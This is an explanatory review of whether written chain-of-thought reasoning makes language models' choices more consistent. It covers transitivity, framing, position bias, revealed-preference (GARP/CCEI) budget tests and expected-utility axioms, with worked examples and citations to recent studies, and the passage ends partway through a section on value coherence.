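# How written reasoning affects the consistency of a language model's choices

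## What is being compared, and what counts as a consistent choice?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People increasingly use these models to make choices, such as which of two summaries is better or which of two harms is worse. A model can output its choice immediately, or it can first write a chain of thought, which is text that works through the question. The evidence so far is mixed on whether writing a chain of thought makes a model's choices more consistent with one another.

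In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios twice, once with reasoning off, so that each model answered directly, and once with reasoning on, so that it wrote a chain of thought first. In one familiar scenario, a runaway trolley is heading toward five workers, and pulling a lever would divert it to a side track where one worker stands. All five models called pulling the lever permissible.

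A choice flip occurs when a model's majority answer to the same question differs between reasoning on and reasoning off. A flip suggests that the chain of thought had some effect, but it does not show which setting gives more consistent choices. Consistency here means agreement among a model's choices under a stated rule. Measuring it requires more than one answer, so a researcher has to repeat the question or ask a related one.

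### Four ways to set up the comparison

The simplest design changes the prompt. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had ten models compare pairs of summaries, search results and story events, first with an instruction to give only the answer and then with a chain of thought. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, stay the same, but models are sensitive to small changes in prompts, so part of any difference may come from the new wording. The design also works best with older models, because a model trained to reason may do so even when the prompt asks for only the answer.

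Many recent models have a switch for reasoning, so the prompt can stay the same too. Madur used this switch, and it probably gives the cleanest comparison available, but it is imperfect. Gemini 3 Flash has no true "off" because its lowest setting still allows a little reasoning. The "on" settings differ even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens per question and Qwen3.5-397B averaged 2,639, so comparing those two mixes the presence of reasoning with the amount of it (and models don't always use the amount a user requests). Comparisons within one model avoid that problem.

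Madur's prompt asked for the verdict first and then two or three sentences of reasoning. The models therefore explained their verdicts in both conditions, and turning reasoning on only added reasoning before the verdict, so neither condition tested a bare answer. The explanation comes too late to affect the verdict, but the request for it could, because it is already in the prompt when the model answers.

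A third design compares a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one, ideally from the same family. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) does this for risky choices, contrasting reasoning models with conversational models. The models in such a comparison can differ in nearly every respect, especially training. Across the 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), the more capable ones had more transitive preferences, so a reasoning model could look more consistent because it is more capable, even if its chain of thought contributed nothing. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* also compares each model with itself under three conditions: no explanation, one sentence of explanation and a full mathematical explanation. The results show that asking for an explanation can change a model's choices. More than half of the reasoning models stayed stable across the three conditions, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo3-32B-Think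 changed significantly when the prompt required a mathematical explanation.

The last design controls for that request better, because both of its conditions contain it. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), the two prompts share their task description, answer format and evaluation criteria. The model must reason and then decide under one prompt, and decide and then explain under the other, so only the order of the text changes. That order can matter a good deal. On the moral dilemmas in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), models scored 0.641 on a utility measure when they decided first and 0.792 when they reasoned first, meaning they chose to save the group over the individual more often when they reasoned first. This design cannot show when the model made its choice, since Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore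 I am. I Think*, could in some cases decode a decision from a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning.

### Reading a choice off a model

With reasoning off, a researcher can often get the probability of a choice directly from a single query, because a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before it writes one. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, labelled two moral violations 1 and 2, told the model to reply with only the number of the worse one, and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token. They then rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one. The rescaling changed little, since the two labels together held at least 98% of the probability on average in each of the five models.

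With reasoning on, the answer comes after a chain of thought, and its probability depends on what that chain happens to contain. Wasson and colleagues ran all their models with reasoning off for this reason. The general relation appears in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025). Call one particular chain of thought a trace. Then

P(choice) = Σ P(trace) × P(choice given trace),

where the sum runs over all the traces that the model could write.

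The lever example can be simplified to two possible traces. In the first, which the model writes 60% of the time, it counts lives and then answers "pull" with probability 0.98. In the second, which it writes 40% of the time, it focuses on the wrongness of killing and then answers "pull" with probability 0.05. The overall probability of pulling is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 0.61. Each trace leads to a nearly certain answer, even though the overall probability makes the model look hesitant. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes this process as a sequence of distributions over the final answer, one for each further step of the trace. In the lever example, the distribution starts out split between the two answers and ends with nearly all the probability on one of them.

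The 0.61 also does not have to match the probability the same model gives with reasoning off. That is a first-token probability, which involves no sum over traces, so it could be 0.95 or 0.3.

Researchers sample traces because nobody can list them all. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) estimates the support for each answer by averaging over independently sampled traces, and a cruder method is to count final answers. Small samples can mislead because the majority answer often changes by chance. If the true probability of "pull" is 0.61, three samples yield a majority for "pull" about 66% of the time, and the majorities of two separate batches of three, from the same model in the same mode, differ about 45% of the time. A researcher who compared such batches across modes would often report choice flips where nothing had changed. Madur took three samples per question, but the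 risk was smaller than in this example because the three verdicts differed on at most 7 of the 100 scenarios in each combination of model and mode.

Making the model always take its most probable next token removes the randomness, but as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, it also follows one path of reasoning and discards the rest, however much probability they have. In the lever example, the model would presumably write the first trace every time, and we would not see the other 39% of its behaviour.

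### Kinds of consistency

The simplest kind of consistency is repeatability. If a model answers the lever question ten times and favours pulling in nine of them, it agrees with its own majority answer 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues call this share self-agreement. With two options, it cannot fall below one half.

Transitivity requires that a model that picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C. If it picks C over A instead, its choices form a cycle. Wasson and colleagues illustrate this with three military targets of equal value. One strike would force civilians to watch soldiers die, another would damage allied tanks, and the third would destroy a religious site. If a model judges the first strike worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, no ranking of the strikes by wrongness is consistent with its answers, even if it justifies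 each of them well.

Transitivity scores need careful interpretation because random choices are more likely to be transitive when there are fewer items. Three items allow eight patterns of pairwise choices, two of which are cycles, so coin flips would pass 75% of the time. With five items, they would pass about 12% of the time (120 of 1,024 patterns). Liu and colleagues report the share of five-item samples without any cycle. A related rule, independence from irrelevant alternatives, applies to whole rankings. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) gives the example of a model that ranks a circle above a square above a triangle. Adding a star to the list should not change the order of those three.

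A consistent model should also make the same choice when the same options are described differently. Saying that 90 of 100 patients survive a treatment is equivalent to saying that 10 of 100 die, so a model that accepts the treatment under one description and rejects it under the other shows a framing effect. Whether a test detects a framing effect can depend on whether it records choices or probabilities. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a case study of a model named Jev, includes an edited framing task on which all 1,000 responses favoured the certain option, in both frames and both answer orders. Jev's choices therefore showed no framing effect on that task, although the probabilities it returned shifted strongly with the frame.

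A model's choice also shouldn't depend on the order of the options or how the question is asked. If a model picks the left-hand summary, it should pick the same summary after the two change places, and it should name the other one when asked which is worse. Zhao and colleagues also check whether a ranking from best to worst is the reverse of a ranking from worst to best. When changing the order changes the choice, the usual cause is position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list. Position bias mostly affects close calls. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), position determined the choice in none of 1,260 comparisons where one option was plainly better, 14% of comparisons that involved a trade-off, and 42% of comparisons between options of equal utility. A test made up of easy pairs will therefore overstate a model's consistency.

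Consistency can also mean agreement between judgment and action. A model might turn down a gamble in a questionnaire but accept it when something is at stake. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) approaches this by keeping the structure of the bets constant while changing the payoffs from abstract tokens to tokens that stand for real stakes, such as computer processors or money.

### Noise, structure and correctness

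A model can fail any of these tests by chance. Choice noise is the variation between answers when the same question is repeated. People show it too. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (2023) gives the example of experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva, in which individuals randomized when they faced the same choice problem several times in a row. A model that is close to indifferent among three options will sometimes produce a cycle in a single round of questions. Structural inconsistency is a contradiction that remains after the noise has averaged out. If a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each nine times in ten, further sampling would strengthen the evidence for the cycle.

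Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise alone could explain inconsistent choices. They had seven models repeatedly compare every pair in sets of 50 items, in both orders, with four wordings and random labels. The utility models that researchers usually fit to pairwise choices assume that a language model has one ranking plus independent noise. On that assumption, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. In nearly every combination of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found larger violations of this rule than the assumption allows, and significant ones remained within a single wording and order. Some violations are cycles. When choosing whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive,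 the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But the rule can also be broken without a cycle, for example if A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. The result therefore does not show that cycles are as widespread as violations.

Their explanation is that a model draws on several rankings, each of them coherent. The arithmetic is that of the old voting paradox, and it applies to traces as well as to voters. Let a third of the traces rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B. Then A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. Every trace is orderly and the total is a cycle. (Chawla and colleagues infer their rankings from patterns of choices and do not read them off any reasoning text. They also concede that correlated noise could look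 much the same.)

Averaging can also hide inconsistency. Wasson and colleagues tested five models on 12 sets of moral comparisons each. In 36 of the 60 cases, a single ranking matched the option the model favored in every pair, but in only 8 did the model favor the higher-ranked option with at least 90% probability in every pair. Yet when they averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, which differed in severity and presentation order, four of the five models appeared transitive. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. Averaging removes noise when the same question is repeated, but it can produce an order the model never followed when the questions differ.

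Consistent choices are not necessarily good ones. A model that always picks the first option is perfectly repeatable, but it ignores what the options say. It also passes a transitivity test if the researcher always lists A before B and C, and B before C. Only swapping the options reveals that the model is choosing by position. Real models can come close to this. When Liu and colleagues collected direct answers about summaries, Mistral-7B avoided cycles in 95.1% of five-item samples but kept its choice after a swap on only 59.9% of pairs. Phi-3-mini did well on both measures when it ordered the events of short stories (97.2% and 85.5%), but it agreed with the human annotators on only 60.2% of pairs.

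### What reasoning might do

The more hopeful of two opposed expectations is that a chain of thought lets a model state a standard, such as minimizing deaths, and apply it to every case, whereas a direct answer might depend on the options' wording or order. Different chains of thought about the same question would then tend to reach the same answer, and the answers to different questions would be consistent with each other.

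The other expectation comes from Liu and colleagues, who found lower transitivity under chain-of-thought prompting and hypothesized that the extra text changes the standard of judgment from one comparison to the next. Comparing A with B might bring up cost, B with C comfort, and C with A safety. Each answer could be reasonable and come out the same on every repetition, yet the three could still form a cycle, so high repeatability would not be evidence against one. The mixture formula is compatible with both expectations, and Wasson and colleagues, who had only direct answers, consider it an open question whether deliberation adds transitive structure.

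## Does reasoning make budget choices more rational?

Economists have a standard test of whether a buyer's purchases are consistent with one another, and researchers have used it on language models since 2023. They give the model a sum to spend, change the prices, have it spend again, and look for contradictions among its purchases. The test doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand what the model ought to buy. Models that answer without written reasoning already do very well on it, so an effect of reasoning is hard to detect.

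### Finding a contradiction

Suppose a model has $10 to spend on two goods, A and B. When A costs $1 and B costs $2, it spends the full $10 on 2 units of A and 4 of B, written (2,4). When A costs $2 and B costs $1, it spends the full $10 on (4,2).

At the original prices, (4,2) would have cost $8. The model could have bought it and spent the other $2 on something extra, but it bought (2,4). After the prices changed, (2,4) would have cost $8, but the model bought (4,2). If more of each good is better, no fixed set of tastes explains both purchases.

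In *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019), a buyer who chooses one bundle when another costs no more directly reveals a preference for the chosen bundle. The preference is strict if the other bundle costs less. The model in the example strictly reveals a preference for each bundle over the other.

If the model had bought (4,3) at the original prices and (3,4) after the change, it would still have spent $10 each time. The other bundle would have cost $11 each time, so the model could not have afforded it, and the two purchases would be consistent.

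Contradictions can also run through a chain. Here a model has $14 to spend on three goods:

| Prices of A, B, C | Bundle bought | Cost of (3,1,3) | Cost of (3,3,1) | Cost of (1,3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $2, $3 | (3,1,3) | $14 | $12 | $16 |
| $3, $1, $2 | (3,3,1) | $16 | $14 | $12 |
| $2, $3, $1 | (1,3,3) | $12 | $16 | $14 |

The model picks (3,1,3) over the cheaper (3,3,1), and (3,3,1) over the cheaper (1,3,3), so it indirectly reveals a preference for (3,1,3) over (1,3,3). But in the last row it buys (1,3,3) when (3,1,3) is cheaper. The three purchases together are contradictory, though any two of them are compatible.

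The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out both kinds of contradiction. If a buyer has revealed a preference for X over Y, directly or through a chain, the buyer must never choose Y when X costs less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea from Samuelson's rule for pairs of choices (1938) through Houthakker's extension to chains (1950) to Afriat's theorem (1967). Economists care about GARP because Afriat proved that a finite set of budget choices satisfies it if and only if some well-behaved utility function could have produced them all. ("Well-behaved" means roughly that more is better and that the function has no jumps and favours mixtures over extremes.) Andrews (2026) concludes from this in *Revealed Rationality* that once a model's choices satisfy GARP, no further test of the same choices can show the model to be irrational in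 this sense.

A set of choices either satisfies GARP or violates it. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how bad the violations are by shrinking the budgets until the violations disappear. In the two-good example, if we count a bundle as affordable only when it costs at most 90% of what the model spent, the limit is $9. The rejected bundles cost $8, so the contradiction remains. At 80%, the limit is $8 and neither rejected bundle costs less than that, so the contradiction disappears. The CCEI is therefore 0.8. It is 12/14, or about 0.86, for the three-good chain and 1 for the consistent pair.

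A CCEI of 1 does not guarantee that GARP holds. Andrews points out that the index misses violations that depend on an exact tie. Suppose the model buys (2,4) for $10 at prices of $1 and $2, when (6,2) would also have cost $10. Later it buys (6,2) for $8 at prices of $1 and $1, when (2,4) would have cost $6. These choices violate GARP, but reducing the budgets even slightly makes (6,2) unaffordable in the first purchase, so the CCEI is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range, the buyer always spends the whole budget, and each choice depends only on its own prices and income. Round prices make ties more likely.

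### Near-perfect scores from direct answers

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the earliest of these tests on a language model. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, divide 100 points between two goods in 25 rounds with varying prices. Each set of 25 rounds used one of four pairs of goods: two risky assets, money today and money in a month, a payment to the model and one to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues repeated each set 100 times.

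Of the 100 sets in each task, 95 contained no violation of GARP in the risk task, 89 in the time task, 81 in the social task and 92 in the food task. According to Andrews, the average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four. GPT-3.5 scored higher than the 347 Americans who did the same tasks. The test was hard to pass by chance, since 99.9% of simulated buyers who chose at random violated GARP. Chen and colleagues describe no step in which the model reasons before it allocates its points, so these scores are best read as scores for direct answers.

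Consistency depended on the format, however. It fell significantly when Chen and colleagues quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and also when they replaced free allocation with a list of 11 options. The drop with the list is harder to interpret because even a buyer with a well-behaved utility function can violate GARP when choosing from a short list, as Chen and colleagues note.

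GPT-3.5 is now several generations old. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and social tasks with four later models, none of them a dedicated reasoning model. The models' baseline scores, averaged over 100 simulations, were as follows.

| Model | CCEI, risk | CCEI, social |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
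| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |

For comparison, average scores in the human experiments that Wang and colleagues list range from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for social choices.

Wang and colleagues then varied the prompt in three ways. Giving the model a persona, such as an age, education level or occupation, had no significant effect on any model's CCEI. Putting all 25 decisions into a single prompt, instead of asking for them one at a time with the earlier exchanges still visible, lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen but not those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Offering 21 fixed allocations instead of a free answer also lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen. The researchers did not ask for reasoning in any condition and required every answer in JSON, a rigid data format, so the experiment measures only direct answers.

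The null result for personas may not be general. Wen (2025), in *Economic rationality under specialization*, gave models specialist roles such as biotechnology expert and economist, and found more GARP violations and lower CCEI scores. Wang and colleagues also assigned occupations, so the two results conflict, and it isn't clear why. Prompt wording might therefore affect consistency by itself, including in studies that use added instructions to turn reasoning on.

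### Little room at the top

A model that scores 1.000 with direct answers cannot score higher with reasoning. GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997, so it could gain at most 0.003. Wang and colleagues calculated that a study of the risk task needs at least 24 simulations per condition to detect a difference of 0.01. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting 0.003 would take roughly 270 per condition.

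Counting GARP violations leaves more room to detect an improvement than averaging the CCEI. In the social task, 19 of GPT-3.5's 100 sets violated GARP, but the violations were so small that they barely moved the average. A researcher looking for an effect of reasoning could therefore compare pass rates instead of average scores, or use a weaker model. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has room to improve on its 0.953 in the risk task and on its lower scores when it had to make all 25 decisions at once.

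A model can also score high by following a simple rule. If it always spends half its money on each good, it passes GARP on any set of budgets. With $10 and prices of $1 and $2, it buys (5,2.5), and when the prices are swapped it buys (2.5,5). Each bundle would have cost $12.50 when the model bought the other. Spending everything on the cheaper good also passes, and so does spending everything on the good listed first in the prompt, as long as the order never changes. The last rule is just position bias, and a model can apply any of the three in a direct answer without weighing the goods against each other, so a CCEI of 1 is weak evidence that the model chose carefully.

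Reasoning could even make choices less consistent, by leading a model to use different rules in different rounds. Suppose that when A costs $1 and B costs $2, a model reasons that it should get the most units, and spends all $10 on A, buying (10,0). Then A falls to $0.80 and B rises to $4. This time the model reasons that it should balance its spending, and puts $5 toward each good, buying (6.25,1.25). Both rules are reasonable, and either would have passed if the model had stuck to it. But the model started buying B just after B became more expensive and A cheaper. At the original prices (6.25,1.25) would have cost $8.75, and at the new ones (10,0) would have cost $8, so the two purchases contradict each other and the CCEI is 0.875. Liu and colleagues suspected the same kind of shift between standards in pairwise comparisons. Studies of direct answers cannot show whether reasoning actually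 causes it in budget choices.

A harder test would have more goods and more budgets. Andrews notes that Chen and colleagues used two goods and relatively few budgets, which was enough for their purposes, and suggests that richer settings would be more demanding. Chen and colleagues observe that with two goods, checking pairs of purchases is equivalent to checking chains, so a contradiction like the one in the three-good table cannot arise. More budgets would make small errors easier to detect. If a model misplaces a few points in one round, this produces a contradiction only when another round has similar enough prices, and 25 random budgets may not include one. A model can easily do thousands of these tasks, which would tire a person.

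The choice of benchmark also matters. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) extends the budget test to moral choices and tests whether a model is too consistent to be explained by random choice. It does not score the budget test as pass or fail, partly because the design itself may force some violations. Comparing the model with random choice is a sensible safeguard against mistaking noise for consistency. But fixed rules such as equal splitting also beat random choice easily, so passing Seror's test does not indicate that the model weighed the moral considerations. The test also would not show whether reasoning had made an already consistent model more consistent.

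### What happens with reasoning on

No published study appears to have given one model the same budgets with and without reasoning and scored both sets of choices by GARP. The experiment would be easy to run. A reasonable start would be to repeat Wang and colleagues' procedure with Llama-3.1-8B and add a condition that asks for a chain of thought before each allocation.

The closest evidence on actual budgets comes from LIRIS's *PyGAAMAS*, an informal code repository that reports CCEI scores for reasoning and conversational models in a 25-round investment game. DeepSeek-R1:7b, a reasoning model, scores a perfect 1.0, but so does GPT-4.5, a conversational model. The smallest version of DeepSeek-R1 scores from 0.15 to 0.83. Even if accurate, these figures compare different models and show no clear advantage for reasoning.

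The CCEI scores probably shouldn't be taken at face value. The repository's description defines a "price" as the return on each point invested and the "budget" as the total return. This reverses the test, because an asset that pays more is treated as more expensive. Suppose an investor puts all 100 points on whichever asset pays more, first A at returns of 0.8 and 0.5, then B when the returns are swapped. This is a sensible way to make money, but the formula as described would give a CCEI of 0.625, while an investor who split the points equally every time would score 1.0. If the code follows the description, a low score could mean that a model responded to the returns.

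Better evidence comes from a different set of axioms. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether models satisfy the four conditions behind expected-utility theory, which describes an agent as choosing the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. They used pairs of options and lotteries, not budgets:

- Completeness requires a definite comparison between any two options. Tak and colleagues asked each question twice with the options swapped, and counted a changed answer or a refusal to compare as a violation.
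- Transitivity rules out cycles among three options.
- Continuity requires that some mixture of a better and a worse outcome be exactly as good as one in between. The model chose repeatedly between $20 for certain and a lottery paying $30 or $10, while the chance of $30 rose from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. Its choices should switch only once.
- Independence requires that adding the same third lottery to both options leave the preference between them unchanged.

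Models complied with the axioms more often with reasoning on than with it off, across model families and sizes, and Tak and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their breakdown by axiom. Because of this gap, they call the use of non-reasoning models in economic settings "fundamentally ungrounded", which seems too strong given how well GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did on budgets. Their comparison is also partly between different models, since their reasoning models include Olmo-3-7B-Thinking, which has its own training.

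The continuity and independence results are also harder to interpret because the prompt tells the model to maximize its monetary gain. The lottery between $30 and $10 is worth more than $20 on average whenever the chance of $30 exceeds 50%, so the model has to do a small calculation and apply the result. A chain of thought gives it room to do that. Better scores on these two axioms may therefore show that reasoning helps a model pursue a goal set by someone else, without making its own preferences more coherent. The completeness and transitivity tests mostly leave the goal open, so they bear more directly on consistency.

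Tak and colleagues also had each model generate the most probable token at every step, so their scores reflect only one chain of thought per question.

Despite high compliance with the axioms, some odd behaviour remained. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B named lower prices for selling an object than for buying the same object. If it would pay up to $6 for a mug and accept $5 for it, a trader could repeatedly sell it the mug for $6 and buy it back for $5. None of the four axiom tests would catch this, since none compares a buying price with a selling price. The model also behaved as though a longer wait for money called for less compensation, while the larger Qwen3-8B mostly showed the expected pattern.

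Reasoning also did not keep choices stable when the prompt assigned the model a mood. Given a gamble and a sure amount, Qwen3-4B normally almost always chose whichever paid more on average. After a prompt to act fearful, it almost never gambled, yet its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, because always refusing to gamble is a consistent policy. This result shows why Andrews recommends holding the model's role fixed within each batch of questions, since a model can be coherent within each of two roles even when its choices in one contradict its choices in the other.

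In the August version of *Revealed Rationality*, which first appeared in February 2026, Andrews writes that models using additional reasoning tokens comply substantially better with axioms. He cites the study by Tak and colleagues for this, so his remark is not independent evidence. It also concerns the four expected-utility axioms rather than GARP, which the paper discusses at length. Andrews also cites work by Paleka and colleagues on forecasts, where models gave logically incompatible probabilities to related events even when they used extended reasoning.

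*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* offers some evidence, from a smaller experiment, that reasoning makes economic choices less random. It compares four models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, each with and without an instruction to explain its reasoning before choosing. For each model it estimates a scale parameter, which is higher when small differences in value settle the choice more reliably. Reasoning generally raised this parameter, from 0.31 to 0.61 in Qwen3-8B. Estimated risk aversion did not change in the same direction across models, and position bias remained. A model can thus become more predictable without its choices depending any more on what the options are worth, and this would look like an improvement on a budget test that always listed the same good first.

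## Does reasoning make pairwise preferences fit together?

Models have more room to improve on pairwise choices than on budget choices, but the evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Tak and colleagues found that choices were more transitive when reasoning was on. In two studies of older models that judged texts, a chain of thought made the judgments less transitive. Some of this conflict may come from differences in decisiveness, because a model that becomes surer of its answers will produce a different number of cycles even if its preferences stay the same.

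### What sharper choices do to cycles

Suppose a model ranks A above B above C, and answers each of the three pairs in line with that ranking with probability p, independently of the others. It can produce a cycle in two ways. It can follow the ranking on A against B and on B against C, then slip and pick C over A. Or it can get A against C right and slip on both of the other pairs. The two probabilities add up to

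p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

The model produces a cycle 21% of the time at p = 0.7 and 4.75% at p = 0.95. A chain of thought that only made the model more certain, raising p from 0.7 to 0.95, would therefore remove more than three quarters of the measured cycles.

Now suppose the majority preferences themselves form a cycle, so that the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability p. A single round of questions produces a cycle if the model follows its majority preference on all three pairs or on none. The probability of this is p³ + (1 − p)³, so the same gain in sharpness, from p = 0.7 to p = 0.95, raises the measured rate from 37% to about 86%.

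A real set of items may contain triplets of both kinds. If a share q of them have cyclic majority preferences, and every pair is equally reliable, the measured rate is

q + (1 − 4q) × p(1 − p).

Sharper answers shrink the last factor, which lowers the measured rate of cycles if fewer than a quarter of the triplets are cyclic in the model's underlying preferences, and raises it if more than a quarter are. The underlying share is probably below a quarter for most models on most tasks, since choosing by coin flip produces cycles at exactly that rate. So if answers get sharper and cycles still become more common, something else has probably changed too.

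Equal reliability is a simplification, because A against C is usually an easier choice than A against B or B against C. The Bradley–Terry model, a common way of fitting utilities to pairwise choices, gives each item a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model implies that A beats C about 84% of the time, which lowers the cycle rate from 21% to 15%.

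Noise is more likely to cause a cycle in larger sets of items. The table gives the chance of at least one cycle when all pairs are equally reliable.

| Reliability of each pair (p) | Three items, one true ranking | Five items, one true ranking | Three items, cyclic majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21% | 81% | 37% |
| 0.90 | 9% | 45% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 4.75% | 26% | 86% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 6% | 97% |

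### When models judge texts

Liu and colleagues used sets of five items, so their results are sensitive to small amounts of noise. Transitivity was lower with a chain of thought in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task, and unchanged in the other. For judgments of summaries, the share of five-item sets without a cycle fell from 93.1% to 79.4% in DeepSeek-chat-v2 and from 88.3% to 42.6% in Llama-2-7B.

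If all comparisons are equally reliable, a fall in p from about 0.99 to 0.96 would be enough to produce the seemingly large drop in DeepSeek-chat-v2. That is three more errors per hundred comparisons, with no change in the underlying ranking. Liu and colleagues may still be right that the extra text shifts the standard of judgment from pair to pair. The drop in Llama-2-7B is harder to attribute to noise, because p would have to fall from about 0.98 to 0.86.

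Some of the transitivity in the direct answers may also have come from a habit of picking by position. With reasoning, Mistral-7B's transitivity on summaries fell from 95.1% to 64.7%, but it kept its choice slightly more often when the two summaries were swapped (65.3% of pairs, up from 59.9%). Picking by position can produce answers without cycles, so weakening the habit can lower transitivity.

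In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found a smaller effect in the same direction. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B pick the better of two chatbot responses from MT-Bench, a question set with human verdicts. The models either gave a verdict at once or wrote a short explanation first. They saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers combined the results in two ways. The first took a verdict from each order and counted a disagreement as a tie. The second averaged the probabilities from the two orders and then picked the winner.

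| Model and method | Intransitive triplets, reasoning off | Intransitive triplets, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate verdicts | 2.2% | 2.6% | 85.6% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o, averaged probabilities | 0.3% | 0.7% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, separate verdicts | 21.8% | 23.4% | 63.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, averaged probabilities | 2.3% | 4.0% | 76.5% | 80.0% |

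Intransitivity was higher with reasoning on in every row, even though accuracy was higher too. But in the rows for separate verdicts, intransitivity includes more than cycles. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, if A beats B and B ties with C, then A must beat C, so a tie between A and C is a violation. Llama often changed its verdict when the order of the responses was swapped, which creates many ties, so its 23.4% is not comparable with the 25% expected from coin flips. The rows for averaged probabilities are closer to true cycle rates because exact ties should be rare there.

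Those rates are very low, and Wang and colleagues give no significance test for the differences. MT-Bench has six responses to each of 160 prompts, so there are at most 3,200 triplets. GPT-4o's rates would then be about 10 and 22 triplets, and triplets that share a pair of responses are not independent.

It's still odd that cycles did not become rarer, since the chain of thought made the verdicts much less spread out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pairwise judgments on MT-Bench fell from 0.114 without reasoning to 0.012 with it, and Llama's fell from 0.331 to 0.186.

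The sharpening probably took place within a single trace. Wang and colleagues generated one chain of thought for each comparison, always taking the most probable next token, and read the probability of the verdict at the end. As with the lever example, a trace can end in near certainty even though other traces would have ended differently. For a close pair, a direct answer might be 52% to 48%, while one trace might mention a factual error and end at 99% for one response. Averaging the two orders doesn't correct this if both traces favor the same response. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not aggregate many chains per comparison. Doing so would show whether the additional cycles are choice noise or structural inconsistency.

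Judging responses also differs from stating preferences, because a judge can be right or wrong. Suppose human annotators rank three responses A over B over C. A direct judge that prefers longer text might rank them C over B over A, which is transitive but wrong on every pair. If reasoning leads the judge to pick A over B and B over C, but it still picks C over A, its accuracy rises from zero to two thirds and its choices form a cycle. Most people would want the second judge. When a model chooses between two states of the world, there is usually no agreed answer, so better accuracy can't make up for a cycle.

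The judging prompt also lists many criteria, such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, without ranking them. So the model can decide one comparison on accuracy and the next on depth, as Liu and colleagues suspected. Reasoning also did not always improve accuracy. On RewardBench, a second benchmark, GPT-4o using averaged probabilities was 90.5% accurate without reasoning and 88.6% accurate with it. Wang and colleagues report the effect of reasoning on transitivity only for MT-Bench.

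Cycles almost disappeared when the model scored each response alone, from 1 to 9. A cycle is impossible if each response gets a single number, such as its average score. Wang and colleagues also compared whole distributions of scores, which can produce cycles, and found at most 0.6% of triplets intransitive. Nearly all the intransitivity therefore arose when the model compared two responses directly, with or without reasoning. However, GPT-4o, a strong judge, was generally less accurate when it scored responses separately than when it saw both.

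### Better and worse versions of one outcome

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested stated preferences by making models choose between statements about the world and fitting a utility function to the answers. They used a Thurstone model, in which each statement has a score, each comparison adds random noise to both scores, and the higher total wins. They concluded that language models' preferences are largely coherent, and more so in larger models.

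Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that a good fit shows this much. They cite an argument by the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices, and they propose testing whether the preferences extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a generator to some other thing X should also prefer a better generator to X. If it prefers the better generator to the ordinary one but X to the better generator, its preferences form a cycle.

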